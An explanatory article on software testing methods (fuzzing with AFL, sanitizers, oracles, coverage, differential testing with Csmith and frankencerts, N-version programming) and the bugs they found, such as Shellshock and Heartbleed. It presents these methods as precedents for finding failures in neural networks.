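# Fuzzing and automated software testing as precedents for finding failures in neural networks

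## What makes unexpected bugs hard to test for?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it does what it should. Much of this is manual. A programmer thinks of a case that might go wrong, works out the right answer and compares it with the program's output. But a programmer who can think of a case for the test could probably think of it while writing the code, and the worst bugs tend to occur in cases nobody thought of. So testers have also built automatic methods that look for failures without needing someone to think of each case first. The best known is fuzzing, which means running a program on very many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. Since 2017 researchers have been trying to apply such methods to neural networks, the learned systems behind image recognisers and chatbots. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*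 (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers on one branch of that work.

### Faults and failures

Testers distinguish between two meanings of "bug". A fault is a mistake in the system, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that the fault causes on some input. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, describe a step between the two. A fault first makes part of the system's internal state wrong, and a user sees a failure only if that wrong state affects the system's external behaviour. Often it never does. A fault that has not yet caused any wrong state is dormant.

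The following invented function has a fault. It should return the price per item of an order, less a discount of 5 for members and for anyone buying more than 100 items.

```
1  def unit_price(total, count, member):
2      discount = None
3      if member or count > 100:
4          discount = 5
5      price = total / count
6      return price - discount
```

Line 2 should set the default discount to 0, but the programmer wrote `None`, Python's marker for "no value". This does no harm for members, because line 4 overwrites it. But when a non-member buys ten items, the program crashes at line 6 because Python can't subtract `None` from a number. A shop that sold only to members could run this code for years without encountering the bug.

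Testing reveals failures, but programmers have to repair the faults that cause them, and it is not always clear which fault caused a failure. A programmer could fix this crash by changing line 2 or by making line 6 skip the subtraction. Because several repairs may remove the same failure, *SWEBOK v4*, the IEEE Computer Society's guide to software engineering, suggests that testers can avoid the ambiguity by talking about failure-causing inputs instead of faults.

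### Why nobody tries everything

A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At ten billion tests a second, testing them all would take roughly 10^21 years. Lumetta (2018) does a similar calculation for the adder in students' laptops, in slides for a university programming course. He counts one more bit of input and gets over 2 × 10^21 years.

Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, made the classic version of the argument about a far smaller machine, a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications. In his lecture *On the reliability of programs*, he calculated that performing them all at 2^14 a second would take 2^40 seconds, or about 30,000 years. The circuit will therefore perform almost none of them in its working life. Nobody knows in advance which ones it will perform,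 so it has to get all of them right, and a test on a sample can miss whole classes of critical cases. This is the reasoning behind Dijkstra's often-repeated remark that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. He proposed studying the mechanism's structure, rather than treating it as a black box, and using that structure to prove the mechanism correct. Most testers followed his advice to study the structure but did not adopt proofs.

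Failures are unevenly spread across the possible inputs, though, which is a large part of why testing works as well as it does. According to NIST, the US standards institute, one or two parameters were enough to trigger most failures in the applications it studied, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. If that holds, a tester can skip nearly all the combinations. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests cover every combination of values for every pair of settings. To choose those tests, somebody must first know what the parameters are. An order form has a short list of them, but nobody could write down such a list for a photograph.

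### How does a tester recognise a failure?

Testers can't try every possible input, so each one decides, knowingly or not, which inputs to try, how to recognise a failure, and when to stop.

The inputs for a test are the easy part, since they can come from the documentation, from reading the code or from a random generator. Lumetta jokingly proposes that each of his students write 125 tests with correct answers, about 5,000 in all. The function he wants to test has 2^32 possible inputs, so the tests would cover about one in 860,000 of them, and the students would have to work out every answer by hand.

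In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether an observed output or behaviour is a failure. The term goes back to William Howden in 1978. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* set out what is now called the oracle problem. She called a program non-testable if no oracle for it exists, or if one exists in theory but is too hard to use in practice. Her clearest example is a program written because nobody knew the answer it was meant to find.

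*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines two properties of a test oracle, which accepts or rejects a behaviour a. Let G be an imaginary oracle that is always right, and D the oracle the tester has. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct (D(a) ⇒ G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). A tester generally cannot have an oracle that is both sound and complete.

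By these definitions, the oracle that treats every crash as a failure is close to complete, since correct behaviour rarely includes a crash, but it is very far from sound. If a member buys ten items for a total of 20, `unit_price` returns 2 − 5, a price of minus 3, and nothing crashes. Early fuzzing relied on the crash rule because it takes no effort to write and applies to any program, but used alone, it misses every wrong answer that doesn't cause a crash.

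Better oracles need more information. Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where that information comes from. The largest group, 317, assumed a formal specification to check against. Another 245 derived an oracle from something else, such as an earlier version of the program or a known relation between its outputs. Only 76 dealt with implicit oracles like the crash rule, and 56 with reducing human labour when no automatic oracle exists. This distribution is a little odd, because Barr and colleagues also observe that most testers in industry have no formal specification and end up checking outputs by hand. Generating inputs faster helps little when a person has to check every output, and they point out that decades of progress in automatic input generation did nothing to solve this problem.

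### When to stop, and what coverage measures

A tester who has found no bugs for a while needs a reason to think the search was thorough. Testers usually choose a coverage criterion, which lists what the tests must exercise, and measure how much of that list the tests covered. The Fuzzing Book's *Code Coverage* defines the two most common criteria. Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every statement. Branch coverage requires each decision in the code, such as an `if`, to come out both true and false across the tests.

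Edge coverage goes down to the level of compiled code. A compiler cuts a program into blocks, which are stretches of instructions that run straight through from top to bottom, and an edge is a jump from one block to the next. Line 3 of `unit_price` asks two questions (is the buyer a member, and if not, is the count above 100?), so it becomes two blocks. The function as a whole has four blocks with five edges between them. Three tests, run one after another, show how the criteria come apart:

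| Test (total, count, member) | Result | Statements so far | Branch outcomes so far | Edges so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 10, yes | 15 | all | 1 of 2 | 2 of 5 |
| 200, 10, no | crash | all | 2 of 2 | 4 of 5 |
| 2000, 200, no | 5 | all | 2 of 2 | 5 of 5 |

The first test runs every line but does not expose the fault on line 2. Branch coverage requires the second test, which exposes the fault. Edge coverage requires one more test, in which a non-member earns the discount by buying in bulk.

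Tools can record all this automatically. *SanitizerCoverage*, part of the widely used LLVM compiler tools, has the compiler insert recording code on every edge. According to its documentation, recording blocks alone is not enough, because when an `if` has no `else`, tests can run every block without taking the jump that skips the body. The compiler solves this by placing an empty dummy block on that jump, and the tool records whether that block runs.

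Suppose the programmer fixes line 2 and all three tests pass. Every criterion is at 100 per cent, but the function still crashes when the count is 0, because line 5 divides by it. The programmer forgot about empty orders, so the code has no line, branch or edge that handles them, and a criterion built from the code can't include them. The Fuzzing Book notes more generally that tests derived from code will not find functionality missing from it.

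The book's running example, a short function that decodes web addresses, has this trouble. In web addresses, a percent sign followed by two hexadecimal digits stands for a single character. The book derives four tests from the documented behaviour, and together they run every statement, take every branch and pass. Yet the function has bugs, which the book leaves readers to look for. The input "50%" triggers one of them. The function reaches the percent sign, reads past the end of the text in search of two digits, and crashes with a different error from the one documented for bad input. Nobody wrote a check for text that stops too early. A generator of short random strings would hit the bug quickly, even with no information about web addresses, because about one in 95 strings drawn from the ordinary keyboard characters ends in a percent sign.

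Coverage is therefore better evidence of what remains untested than of what is safe. *SWEBOK v4* says coverage can help testers decide when to stop but is not enough by itself, and that they should also weigh the cost of further testing against the cost of the failures that may remain.

### What changes when the program is a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation full of numbers that no person chose. It takes its input as a list of numbers (for a small picture, the brightness of each pixel) and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron does one small sum. In a common version it computes

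a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the numbers coming in, the w's are the neuron's weights, b is a constant and the result a is its activation, which goes on to the next layer. Training sets the weights. An automatic procedure runs the network on examples with known answers, measures how far off it is and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, again and again. A network that reads handwritten digits from pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, with one layer of 100 neurons and then 10 outputs, has 79,510 of these learned numbers. Large language models have many billions.

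The code that runs the network is short. It multiplies, adds, replaces negatives with zero and moves to the next layer. The same code could run a digit reader or a tumour detector, with only the weights and layer sizes changed. Any input, even a picture of static, runs practically every line, so statement and branch coverage reach their maximum almost at once and give the tester almost no information. For this reason, some researchers measure how many neurons the tests activate instead. Guo and colleagues write that ordinary software has explicit control logic, while a network's decisions are implicit in its architecture and parameters. Dijkstra's advice to look inside the mechanism assumed that someone had designed the inside for people to understand.

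The word "fault" is also awkward for neural networks. If a network mistakes a cyclist for a lamp post, the cause may lie in the training examples, the training procedure or some pattern spread across thousands of weights, and there is no single line of code to correct. "Failure" fits neural networks much better. For Guo and colleagues, the tester looks for inputs on which the model's answer differs from the expected one, and a tester can find such inputs without knowing the cause.

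A neural network usually has no written specification, because people train networks for jobs whose rules they cannot write down. No one can define "picture of a cyclist" in terms of pixel values that a program could check, so labelled examples stand in for a definition. The oracle, which decides whether an output is correct, is then a person who looks at the picture. Guo and colleagues name the cost and labour of collecting correct answers as one of the main obstacles to testing these models. Treating every crash as a bug helps little here, because a wrong label has the same form as a right one.

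Developers usually work around this with a held-out test set, labelled examples kept out of training and used afterwards to measure accuracy. That gives a fair estimate of how often the model is right on inputs of the same kind, but it is a poor way to find rare failures. Suppose a model goes wrong on one input in 10,000. A random test set of 10,000 examples has about a 37 per cent chance of containing no such input, while a service that handles a million inputs a day will fail on about a hundred of them. Average accuracy can also obscure failures concentrated in one kind of input. If 20 of the 10,000 test pictures show cyclists at night in the rain, a model can get every one of them wrong and still score 99.8 per cent.

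A larger test set would help with both of these, up to a point. It would help much less with situations that nobody thought to collect, because those are usually missing from both the training and test examples. Even the 28-by-28 digit reader, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, has 2^6272 possible inputs, and its developers will have labelled a few tens of thousands of them.

This is the same problem as the forgotten empty order, on a much larger scale. Software testers found ways to reach cases that no one had anticipated, but the programs they tested often crash when they go wrong and have branches to count. Can the same methods find unanticipated failures in a trained model, which has neither crashes nor branches to count?

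## How does coverage-guided fuzzing find bugs that reviewers miss?

Fuzzing takes its name from `fuzz`, a program that prints random characters. One of its creators was working from home over a phone line during a storm, and the rain added stray characters to what he typed. He was surprised that they crashed basic, everyday programs. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) investigated how common such crashes were. They fed streams of up to 100,000 random characters to 88 utilities, including text editors, compilers and the mail program, and counted each crash or hang as a failure.

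Miller and colleagues tested six versions of UNIX at length, and between 24 and 33 per cent of the utilities failed on each. IBM's AIX had gone through commercial product testing, but 12 of its 49 utilities failed, and they judged it to be as prone to these errors as the other versions.

Many of the failures happened because the programmer assumed something about the input and never checked it. The sorting utility `tsort` set aside 50 characters for each word it read, whatever the word's length. The equation typesetter `eqn` relied on every character having a code below 128. A debugger read characters until it reached the end of a line, so it looped forever if the file ended in the middle of a line.

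Random testing kept finding crashes for years. *Fuzz Revisited* (1995) reported that a "distressingly large number" of UNIX utilities still crashed. A later repeat on Apple computers, *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing*, found that only 7 per cent of 135 command-line utilities crashed, but 22 of 30 graphical programs crashed or hung.

### How AFL searches

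Random characters rarely get far into a program that expects structured input. An image viewer checks the first few bytes of a file and rejects anything that doesn't look like an image, so nearly all random files exercise the same few lines. Coverage-guided fuzzing gets further by keeping any input that makes the program execute something new, and then mutating that input again. The tool that made this approach popular is American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013. It works in a loop:

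1. Take an input from the queue. At the start, the queue holds only the seeds, which are the starting inputs that the tester supplies.
2. Make a small automatic change to it (a mutation).
3. Run the program on the changed input and record which edges it takes, meaning which jumps between blocks of code.
4. If the program crashes or runs far longer than usual, save the input for a person to examine.
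5. If the program took an edge that no earlier input had taken, add the changed input to the queue. Otherwise discard it, and start again.

To record edges, AFL adds a few instructions to every block when it compiles the program, a step called instrumentation. It gives each block a random number and uses the numbers of the two blocks an edge joins to calculate that edge's slot in a table of about 65,000 counters. Suppose block A has the number 12 and block B has 10. When the program jumps from A to B, the added code halves A's number to get 6, then combines it with B's number by XOR, an operation that writes a 1 wherever two binary numbers differ. This gives slot 12. A jump from B to A halves B's number instead, which gives slot 9. Without the halving, both jumps would land in slot 6, and AFL would count them as the same edge.

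Two edges sometimes share a slot in the coverage table by accident. According to the *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz*, which describes the original tool and is maintained by its successor project, AFL++, this affects about 1.5 per cent of edges in a program with 2,000 branches and 30 per cent in one with 50,000. Zalewski accepted these collisions because a fuzzer has to check the table after every run, and a small table is quick to check.

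The counters also show how many times the program took each edge, which AFL sorts into ranges: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. AFL also treats an input as new if it moves an edge's count into a new range, so it keeps an input that makes a loop run twice instead of once but ignores a change from 47 runs to 48. It also ignores the overall order of the jumps, because a program with a loop has a practically unlimited number of complete paths, and a fuzzer that kept an input for every new path would soon fill its queue with near-copies.

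The mutations are crude and require no information about what the bytes mean. AFL first works through an input systematically, flipping bits, adding and subtracting small numbers, and inserting values that often cause trouble, such as 0 or the largest integer the computer can store. It then applies random changes in stacks of 2 to 128 and sometimes splices two inputs together.

### A reward for partial progress

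Consider a program that crashes when its first four bytes are "FUZZ". A programmer could write the check in two ways:

```
# one byte at a time
if data[0] == "F":
    if data[1] == "U":
        if data[2] == "Z":
            if data[3] == "Z":
                crash()

# all four at once
if data[0:4] == "FUZZ":
    crash()
```

A byte has 256 possible values, so randomly generating a specific four-byte value takes 256⁴ tries on average, or about 4.3 billion. At a thousand runs a second, that is about 50 days.

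A simple coverage-guided fuzzer might start from "AAAA" and set one randomly chosen byte to a random value on each try. It has a one in four chance of choosing the first byte and a one in 256 chance of setting it to "F", so it needs 1,024 tries on average to reach "FAAA". In the byte-by-byte version, "FAAA" passes the first check and takes a new edge, so the fuzzer keeps it and works from there. Each of the other three letters also takes 1,024 tries on average, so the total is about 4,100 tries, which takes around four seconds.

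In the other version, "FAAA" takes the same edges as "AAAA", so the fuzzer discards it. It would also discard "FUAA" and "FUZA". A fuzzer that changes one byte at a time will therefore never reach "FUZZ", and one that changes several at once has to get all four right in a single try, which is no better than blind guessing.

Both versions have the same bug, and a test that triggers it runs every line of either one. But coverage rises before the crash in only one of them. Coverage guidance helps mainly when coverage increases as the search gets closer to a failure.

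Testers can restore the signal by rewriting the comparison to check one byte at a time, or by giving the fuzzer a dictionary of strings that the program's input format uses, so that it can insert "FUZZ" whole. Both methods require a person or tool to notice the comparison first.

### How much of this comes from coverage?

Zalewski tested this on GNU patch, a program that applies a list of edits (a "diff") to a file. He started from a dummy text file that was not a diff at all. The AFL++ whitepaper has the results:

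| Guidance | Edges reached | Most advanced input produced |
|---|---|---|
| None (seed only) | 163 | – |
| Blind mutation, similar number of runs | 265 | First 4 bytes of a diff |
| New blocks | 1,130 | Almost valid diff |
| New edges | 2,070 | Diff with one edit section |
| New edges and counts (full AFL) | 2,597 | Diff with four edit sections |

With coverage guidance, the fuzzer produced diffs without being given a description of the diff format. But this experiment covered only one program, and it measured how much code the fuzzer reached, not how many bugs it found. In a second experiment on the same program, with a valid diff as the seed, full AFL found one crash and the other methods found none, but a single crash is too little evidence to compare the methods.

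Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues ran a larger comparison in *Registered Report* (2022) to see which parts of AFL mattered. They ran modified versions of AFL on 25 programs with known bugs for 23 hours each, and repeated every run 20 times. One experiment tested the rule for keeping inputs. AFL uses novelty search, which keeps an input if it does anything new, even if it executes very little code overall. Some other fuzzers score each input, such as by the amount of code it executes, and keep only those that beat the highest score so far. These fuzzers throw away a short input that reaches rarely executed code if a longer one has already executed more code.

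AFL's novelty search averaged 83.3 on a scale where 100 would mean the best bug-finding result on every program. Keeping only record-breaking inputs averaged 70.2, and combining the two rules averaged 83.1, so the record-breaking rule added nothing to novelty search. But used alone, that rule was the best of the three on four of the 25 programs, including the interpreter for the web language PHP, where it barely increased coverage. Fioraldi and colleagues suggest that PHP's bugs lay close to where the search started, while the two versions that used novelty explored the rest of a very large program.

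AFL's counters, which record how often a program takes each edge, did worse at finding bugs than their reputation suggested. A version of AFL that recorded only whether the program took an edge averaged 88.1 for bugs, against 74.4 for ordinary AFL. Ordinary AFL was slightly ahead on code coverage, which was measured on a separate set of programs. A finer definition of "new" fills the queue with nearly identical inputs, and the fuzzer spends its time on those. These were the first two of nine planned experiments, but they suggest that a more detailed coverage signal is not always better.

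### Turning silent errors into crashes

AFL relies on crashes to detect bugs, so it misses even many memory errors in languages such as C. If `tsort` reads a 51-letter word into a space for 50, the last letter overwrites whatever is next in memory. The program could then crash immediately, an hour later, or never.

Tools called sanitizers make such errors visible. AddressSanitizer, the best known, puts a forbidden zone around each piece of memory the program uses and has the compiler insert a check before every read and write. The 51st letter lands in the forbidden zone, and the program stops with an error report. Other sanitizers catch the use of memory that the program never set, arithmetic whose result the language leaves undefined, and conflicts between parts of a program that run at the same time.

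Sanitizers stop the program as soon as certain internal errors occur, such as an invalid memory write, before the error has any effect a user could see. A fuzzer therefore only has to find an input that causes the bad write, which is much easier than finding one where the write also does visible damage.

### What human reviewers catch

Many software projects require code review, in which at least one other programmer reads a change before it goes into the product. Reviewers find security flaws, but not reliably. In one controlled experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some may just have been more willing to report a possible flaw. In another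 experiment, 146 participants were given code that did not check its input properly. When nothing in the code suggested a familiar kind of attack, many missed the flaw even after a prompt.

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews*, studied real reviews from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. They collected 516 reviews in which someone caught a security defect and 374 in which the reviewers approved a change that contained one. The kinds of defect in the two groups were very different:

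| Kind of defect | Reviews that caught one | Reviews that missed one |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between parallel tasks | 109 | 13 |
| Access outside a memory buffer | 42 | 16 |
| Missing or wrong checks on input | 9 | 72 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |

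Paul and colleagues gathered the two groups separately, from review comments and from a bug tracker, so the overall balance between them depends on how they searched, and these figures are not detection rates. The differences between rows are more informative. Reviewers did well when a few lines were enough to show the problem, as with a call to a dangerous function, but badly when finding it required running the code or following a resource through a large part of the program.

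Some of the defects that reviewers missed are natural targets for a fuzzer. Fuzzers produce bad input, and AddressSanitizer catches programs that use memory after releasing it. Faulty access control is a harder target, because a program that shows a file to the wrong person doesn't crash. The comparison may also be biased, because people found the missed defects later by other means. If they often used a fuzzer, the sample will overrepresent the bugs that fuzzers are good at finding.

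Paul and colleagues fitted a statistical model and found that the number of reviewers made no significant difference to whether a defect was missed, and that reviewers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss one. The second result might only mean that experienced reviewers get the harder changes.

### Shellshock and Heartbleed

In September 2014, a serious flaw in bash became public under the name Shellshock. Bash is the program that runs typed commands on most Linux systems. It also accepted function definitions from environment variables, which are named pieces of text that one program passes to another. After reading a definition, bash executed whatever text followed it. Web servers often copy parts of a visitor's request into environment variables, so a stranger could run commands on someone else's server.

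Software vendors had known privately about the problem for about two weeks when the maintainer of bash released a patch on 24 September. Security researchers then scrutinized the same small part of bash intensely and reported three more flaws within days.

Zalewski gave AFL a single seed, a minimal function definition, with a harness (the small program that feeds a fuzzer's inputs to the code under test) that put each variant into an environment variable and started bash. As Zalewski (2014), in *the other bash RCEs (CVE-2014-6277 and CVE-2014-6278)*, reported, a couple of hours on one processor core were enough to hit three of the four known flaws and two new ones. One of the new flaws made bash use memory that it had never set. The other let an attacker run commands directly on machines that had only the first patches. The input that triggered it contained this fragment:

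```
>_[$($())]
```

A reviewer would probably not think of that text. Even its discoverer was not sure what went wrong inside bash when bash read it.

People still did much of the work. They found the first flaws, which made this code worth fuzzing, and Zalewski chose the seed and wrote the harness. Florian Weimer, one of the researchers, had written the most useful repair, a patch that kept untrusted text away from this part of bash in normal use. Anyone who had installed it was already safe from the two new flaws before they became public.

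Heartbleed, from the same year, is a less clear case, although people often cite it as an argument for fuzzing. The bug was in OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts much of the traffic on the web. A computer connected to a server can send it a short "heartbeat" message and ask for the same message back. The request includes the message's length, and OpenSSL did not check that this length was correct. As *Attack of the week OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014) explains, an attacker could claim to have sent a much longer message and receive up to 64 kilobytes of the server's memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys.

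According to *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (2014), a graduate student introduced the Heartbleed bug in 2011, and a consultant approved the update without catching it. *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* credits the first discovery to Neel Mehta and his team at Google, who found the bug by reading the source code on 21 March 2014. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish testing company, found it independently about twelve days later with their fuzzing tool, Defensics.

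A server leaking memory through Heartbleed sends a normal-looking reply and keeps running, so Codenomicon's engineers needed more than the crash rule to find the bug. Ari Takanen, the company's research chief, told eWEEK that his team found it while improving SafeGuard, a Defensics feature that checks for privacy and safety weaknesses as well as crashes. Heartbleed is therefore better evidence for the value of a good oracle than for coverage guidance, and it isn't evidence that reading code doesn't work.

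### What continuous fuzzing finds

The largest record of fuzzing's results comes from OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google has run since 2016 for widely used open-source software. Each project's developers write the harnesses, and Google's computers fuzz each new version of the code with AFL and similar tools, combined with sanitizers. By May 2025, Google had counted more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs found and fixed across 1,000 projects.

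Ding and Le Goues, in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, analysed 23,907 OSS-Fuzz bug reports from 316 projects, up to October 2020. About 52 per cent were bugs that mainly make a program stop or become unusable, for instance by running too long or using up all the memory. Another 23 per cent, such as integer overflows and divisions by zero, showed that the program's logic had departed from what its author intended. Memory errors that could leak data, as Heartbleed did, made up 14 per cent. Only 2 per cent were writes past the end of a buffer, often the most dangerous kind because they can let an attacker take control of the program.

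Most of the bugs that continuous fuzzing finds are thus less serious than the famous cases suggest, but it finds them quickly. The median time from a bug's introduction to its report was five days, and half of the bugs that developers fixed took 5.3 days or less to fix. Heartbleed, by contrast, went unfixed for two years. The five-day median covers only bugs that the fuzzers found, so it doesn't show how long the others lasted or how many there were.

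Fuzzing also has practical limits. About 13 per cent of the reports were of bugs that did not reliably reappear when someone reran the same input, and developers left 86 per cent of those unfixed. Some bugs occur so often that they stop the fuzzer from getting further into the program and finding any other bugs there. Ding and Le Goues found that developers still took longer to fix these, a median of 12 days against 4 for other bugs.

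### Why the search reaches inputs a reader skips

Reviewers read code with some idea of what it is for. This mostly helps, since it lets them notice that a discount is wrong or a password check is missing, but it also steers their attention towards the inputs the programmer had in mind. Someone who reads a loop that runs "until the end of the line" pictures a file made of complete lines. Miller and colleagues guessed that whoever wrote the debugger that hung had thought a file was unlikely to end in the middle of a line, and a reviewer with the same picture would probably have agreed.

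Their strangest bug involved two pieces of code that each looked reasonable alone. In the command interpreter `csh`, an exclamation mark means "repeat the last command that began with these letters". The random characters included `!o%8f`. No earlier command began with `o%8f`, so `csh` built an error message containing those characters and passed it to a standard printing function. That function treats a percent sign as an instruction to insert a value, but there was no value to insert, and on one of the systems `csh` crashed. To predict this, a reviewer of the printing code would have had to wonder whether the name of a missing command could contain a percent sign, while `fuzz` triggered the crash just by printing random characters.

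Coverage-guided fuzzing is more useful than purely random testing because a mutated seed still meets most of a program's assumptions. It gets past the early checks and then breaks one or two assumptions deep inside the code, whereas purely random input breaks all of them at once and is usually rejected at the first check. Neither a programmer nor a reviewer would think of a file that is correct except for one absurd length field, for example. The fuzzer also runs the real program, so it can find bugs without analyzing how distant parts of the code affect one another.

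But a search that doesn't use the programmer's intention can't detect when the program violates it. A fuzzer run on the `unit_price` function would soon report the crash on empty orders but miss the negative prices.

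## How can a tester catch wrong answers without knowing the right ones?

Catching the negative prices in `unit_price` by computing the right price for every test would require writing a second `unit_price`. Testers have two main ways to avoid this. In differential testing, they give the same input to several systems that should agree, and inspect any disagreements. In metamorphic testing, they give one system several related inputs whose outputs should also be related in a known way. Both methods can show that at least one answer is wrong without producing the right one.

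### Comparing programs that should agree

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) introduced the term "differential testing" and describes work on C compilers at the computer company DIGITAL. A compiler translates a program's text into instructions that a processor can run. Many companies write compilers for C, and a program should behave the same whichever one translates it. McKeeman's team generated random C programs, gave each to several compilers and looked only at the tests where the results differed. In nearly all tests the results agreed, so these took computer time but no human effort.

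The team generated tests at seven levels of quality. The lowest level was random characters, which rarely got past a compiler's first checks. Higher levels used correctly spelled words, then grammatical programs, and the highest produced programs that run, print their results and look something like real code. Even the low levels found bugs. One compiler crashed on the number `1E1000`, a 1 followed by a thousand zeros. Other tests exposed wrong answers, such as a compiler that treated `if (1.1)` as false, although C counts every nonzero number as true.

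A random program of 500 lines makes a poor bug report, so the team's tools kept deleting pieces of it as long as the failure remained. This usually left a few lines, often after 10,000 or more compilations. Developers still did not welcome the reports, and a typical reply was "Nobody would do that." McKeeman concedes that a team with a long list of known bugs has little use for a tool that finds more. He recommends the method for software that is already in fairly good shape.

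The second system can also be an older version of the first. Engineers at Google run two versions of a system on the same input, a practice Gulzar, Zhu and Han describe in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*. This works well for catching accidental changes, but a bug in the old version will usually be in the new one too, so their outputs will match.

### How Csmith writes programs with one right answer

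Two correct C compilers can disagree about the same program, because the C standard does not always define what a program should do. The standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, where a compiler may do anything, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where it may choose among several options. Adding 1 to the largest signed integer, for example, is undefined. Random C programs often contain one of these behaviours, and when they do, a disagreement is not evidence of a compiler bug.

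*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a program generator that avoids all of them. Csmith builds a program piece by piece, randomly picking a kind of statement that C's grammar allows at that point, such as an assignment or a loop, and choosing or creating the variables the statement needs. It then works out which variables the new piece might read or change and where any pointers (variables that hold memory addresses) could point. If the piece could cause undefined behaviour, Csmith discards it and tries again. Some dangers depend on values that exist only when the program runs, so Csmith also wraps risky arithmetic in small functions that check for overflow.

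The finished program combines the final values of its variables into one number, a checksum, and prints it. The tester compiles the program with several compilers, runs each compiled version and compares the checksums. If two checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong. With three or more compilers, a majority vote suggests which.

In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. These included 79 in GCC, the usual compiler on Linux, and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another. One version of GCC, which came with Ubuntu Linux, mistranslated this function:

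```
int foo (void) {
  signed char x = 1;
  unsigned char y = 255;
  return x > y;
}
```

The function asks whether 1 is greater than 255, and the compiled program answered yes.

Csmith reached little compiler code that existing tests had missed, although Yang and colleagues had expected it to find bugs that way. GCC's own test suite executed 75.13 per cent of the compiler's lines, and adding 10,000 Csmith programs raised that to 75.58 per cent. Branch coverage rose from 46.26 to 47.11 per cent, and the LLVM figures changed even less. Most of the code involved had therefore run many times without failing, and the bugs appeared only when a program combined language features in unusual ways. They guess that line and branch coverage are too shallow to capture these combinations.

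They also tested CompCert, a compiler with a computer-checked proof that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found six bugs in CompCert that silently produced wrong code, all in the front end, which the proof did not cover. Another problem came from the proof's description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a certain number. Csmith found no bugs in the middle stages, where the other compilers had many. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith had found no wrong-code errors. This is decent support for Dijkstra's advice to prove programs correct, provided the proof covers the parts that matter.

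### Frankencerts

Differential testing also works on security rules, which a program can break without crashing. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server sends a certificate, a file signed by a certificate authority to confirm that the server belongs to the bank. The browser must check who signed the certificate, whether it has expired and what the signer had permission to sign. If it accepts a bad certificate, an attacker can impersonate the bank.

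Several free libraries perform these checks, and all of them should follow the same standard. Their own test suites contained only 9 to 54 certificates each, according to the slides for *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*. In the 2014 paper of that name, Brubaker, Jana and colleagues collected 243,246 real certificates from the internet and cut them into parts. They then assembled 8,127,600 "frankencerts", taking each field from a different randomly chosen certificate, and signed them with an authority that they had set every library to trust. A frankencert has the right format, but its contents may break one or more rules.

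The libraries disagreed in 208 distinct ways, which Brubaker and colleagues traced to 15 root causes by reading the source code. One of the worst was in the GnuTLS library. Certificates in the old version 1 format have no field that shows whether the holder may certify others. GnuTLS's developers meant to accept a version 1 authority only if the user's computer already trusted it, but they controlled this with two settings and changed only one. If a user's computer trusted a version 1 authority, as was common, anyone with an ordinary certificate from that authority could issue a fake certificate for any website. None of the real certificates in the collection would have triggered this bug.

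The majority of libraries was not always right. A certificate authority can forbid the one below it from creating further authorities. Brubaker and colleagues tested chains in which a restricted authority had signed a final certificate that was also marked as belonging to an authority. The standard allows this at the end of a chain, but only GnuTLS and MatrixSSL accepted it, and MatrixSSL did so only because it ignored the restriction altogether. A tester who trusted the majority would have reported a bug in GnuTLS, the one library that implemented the rule correctly.

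### Do programs fail independently?

Differential testing misses an error if every system gives the same wrong answer. The method therefore assumes that separately written programs will make different mistakes. Engineers hoped the same would be true in N-version programming, in which several teams each write their own version of a program and a voting system picks the majority answer while the programs run. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its wing slats and flaps.

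Knight and Leveson tested this premise in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared them with a 28th version that had already passed several million tests.

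The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs. If the failures were independent, the chance that two or more programs would fail on the same input is

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

where P₀ is the chance that none fails and P₁ the chance that exactly one does. Both follow from the programs' individual failure rates, and the result is about 126 joint failures in a million tests. There were 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

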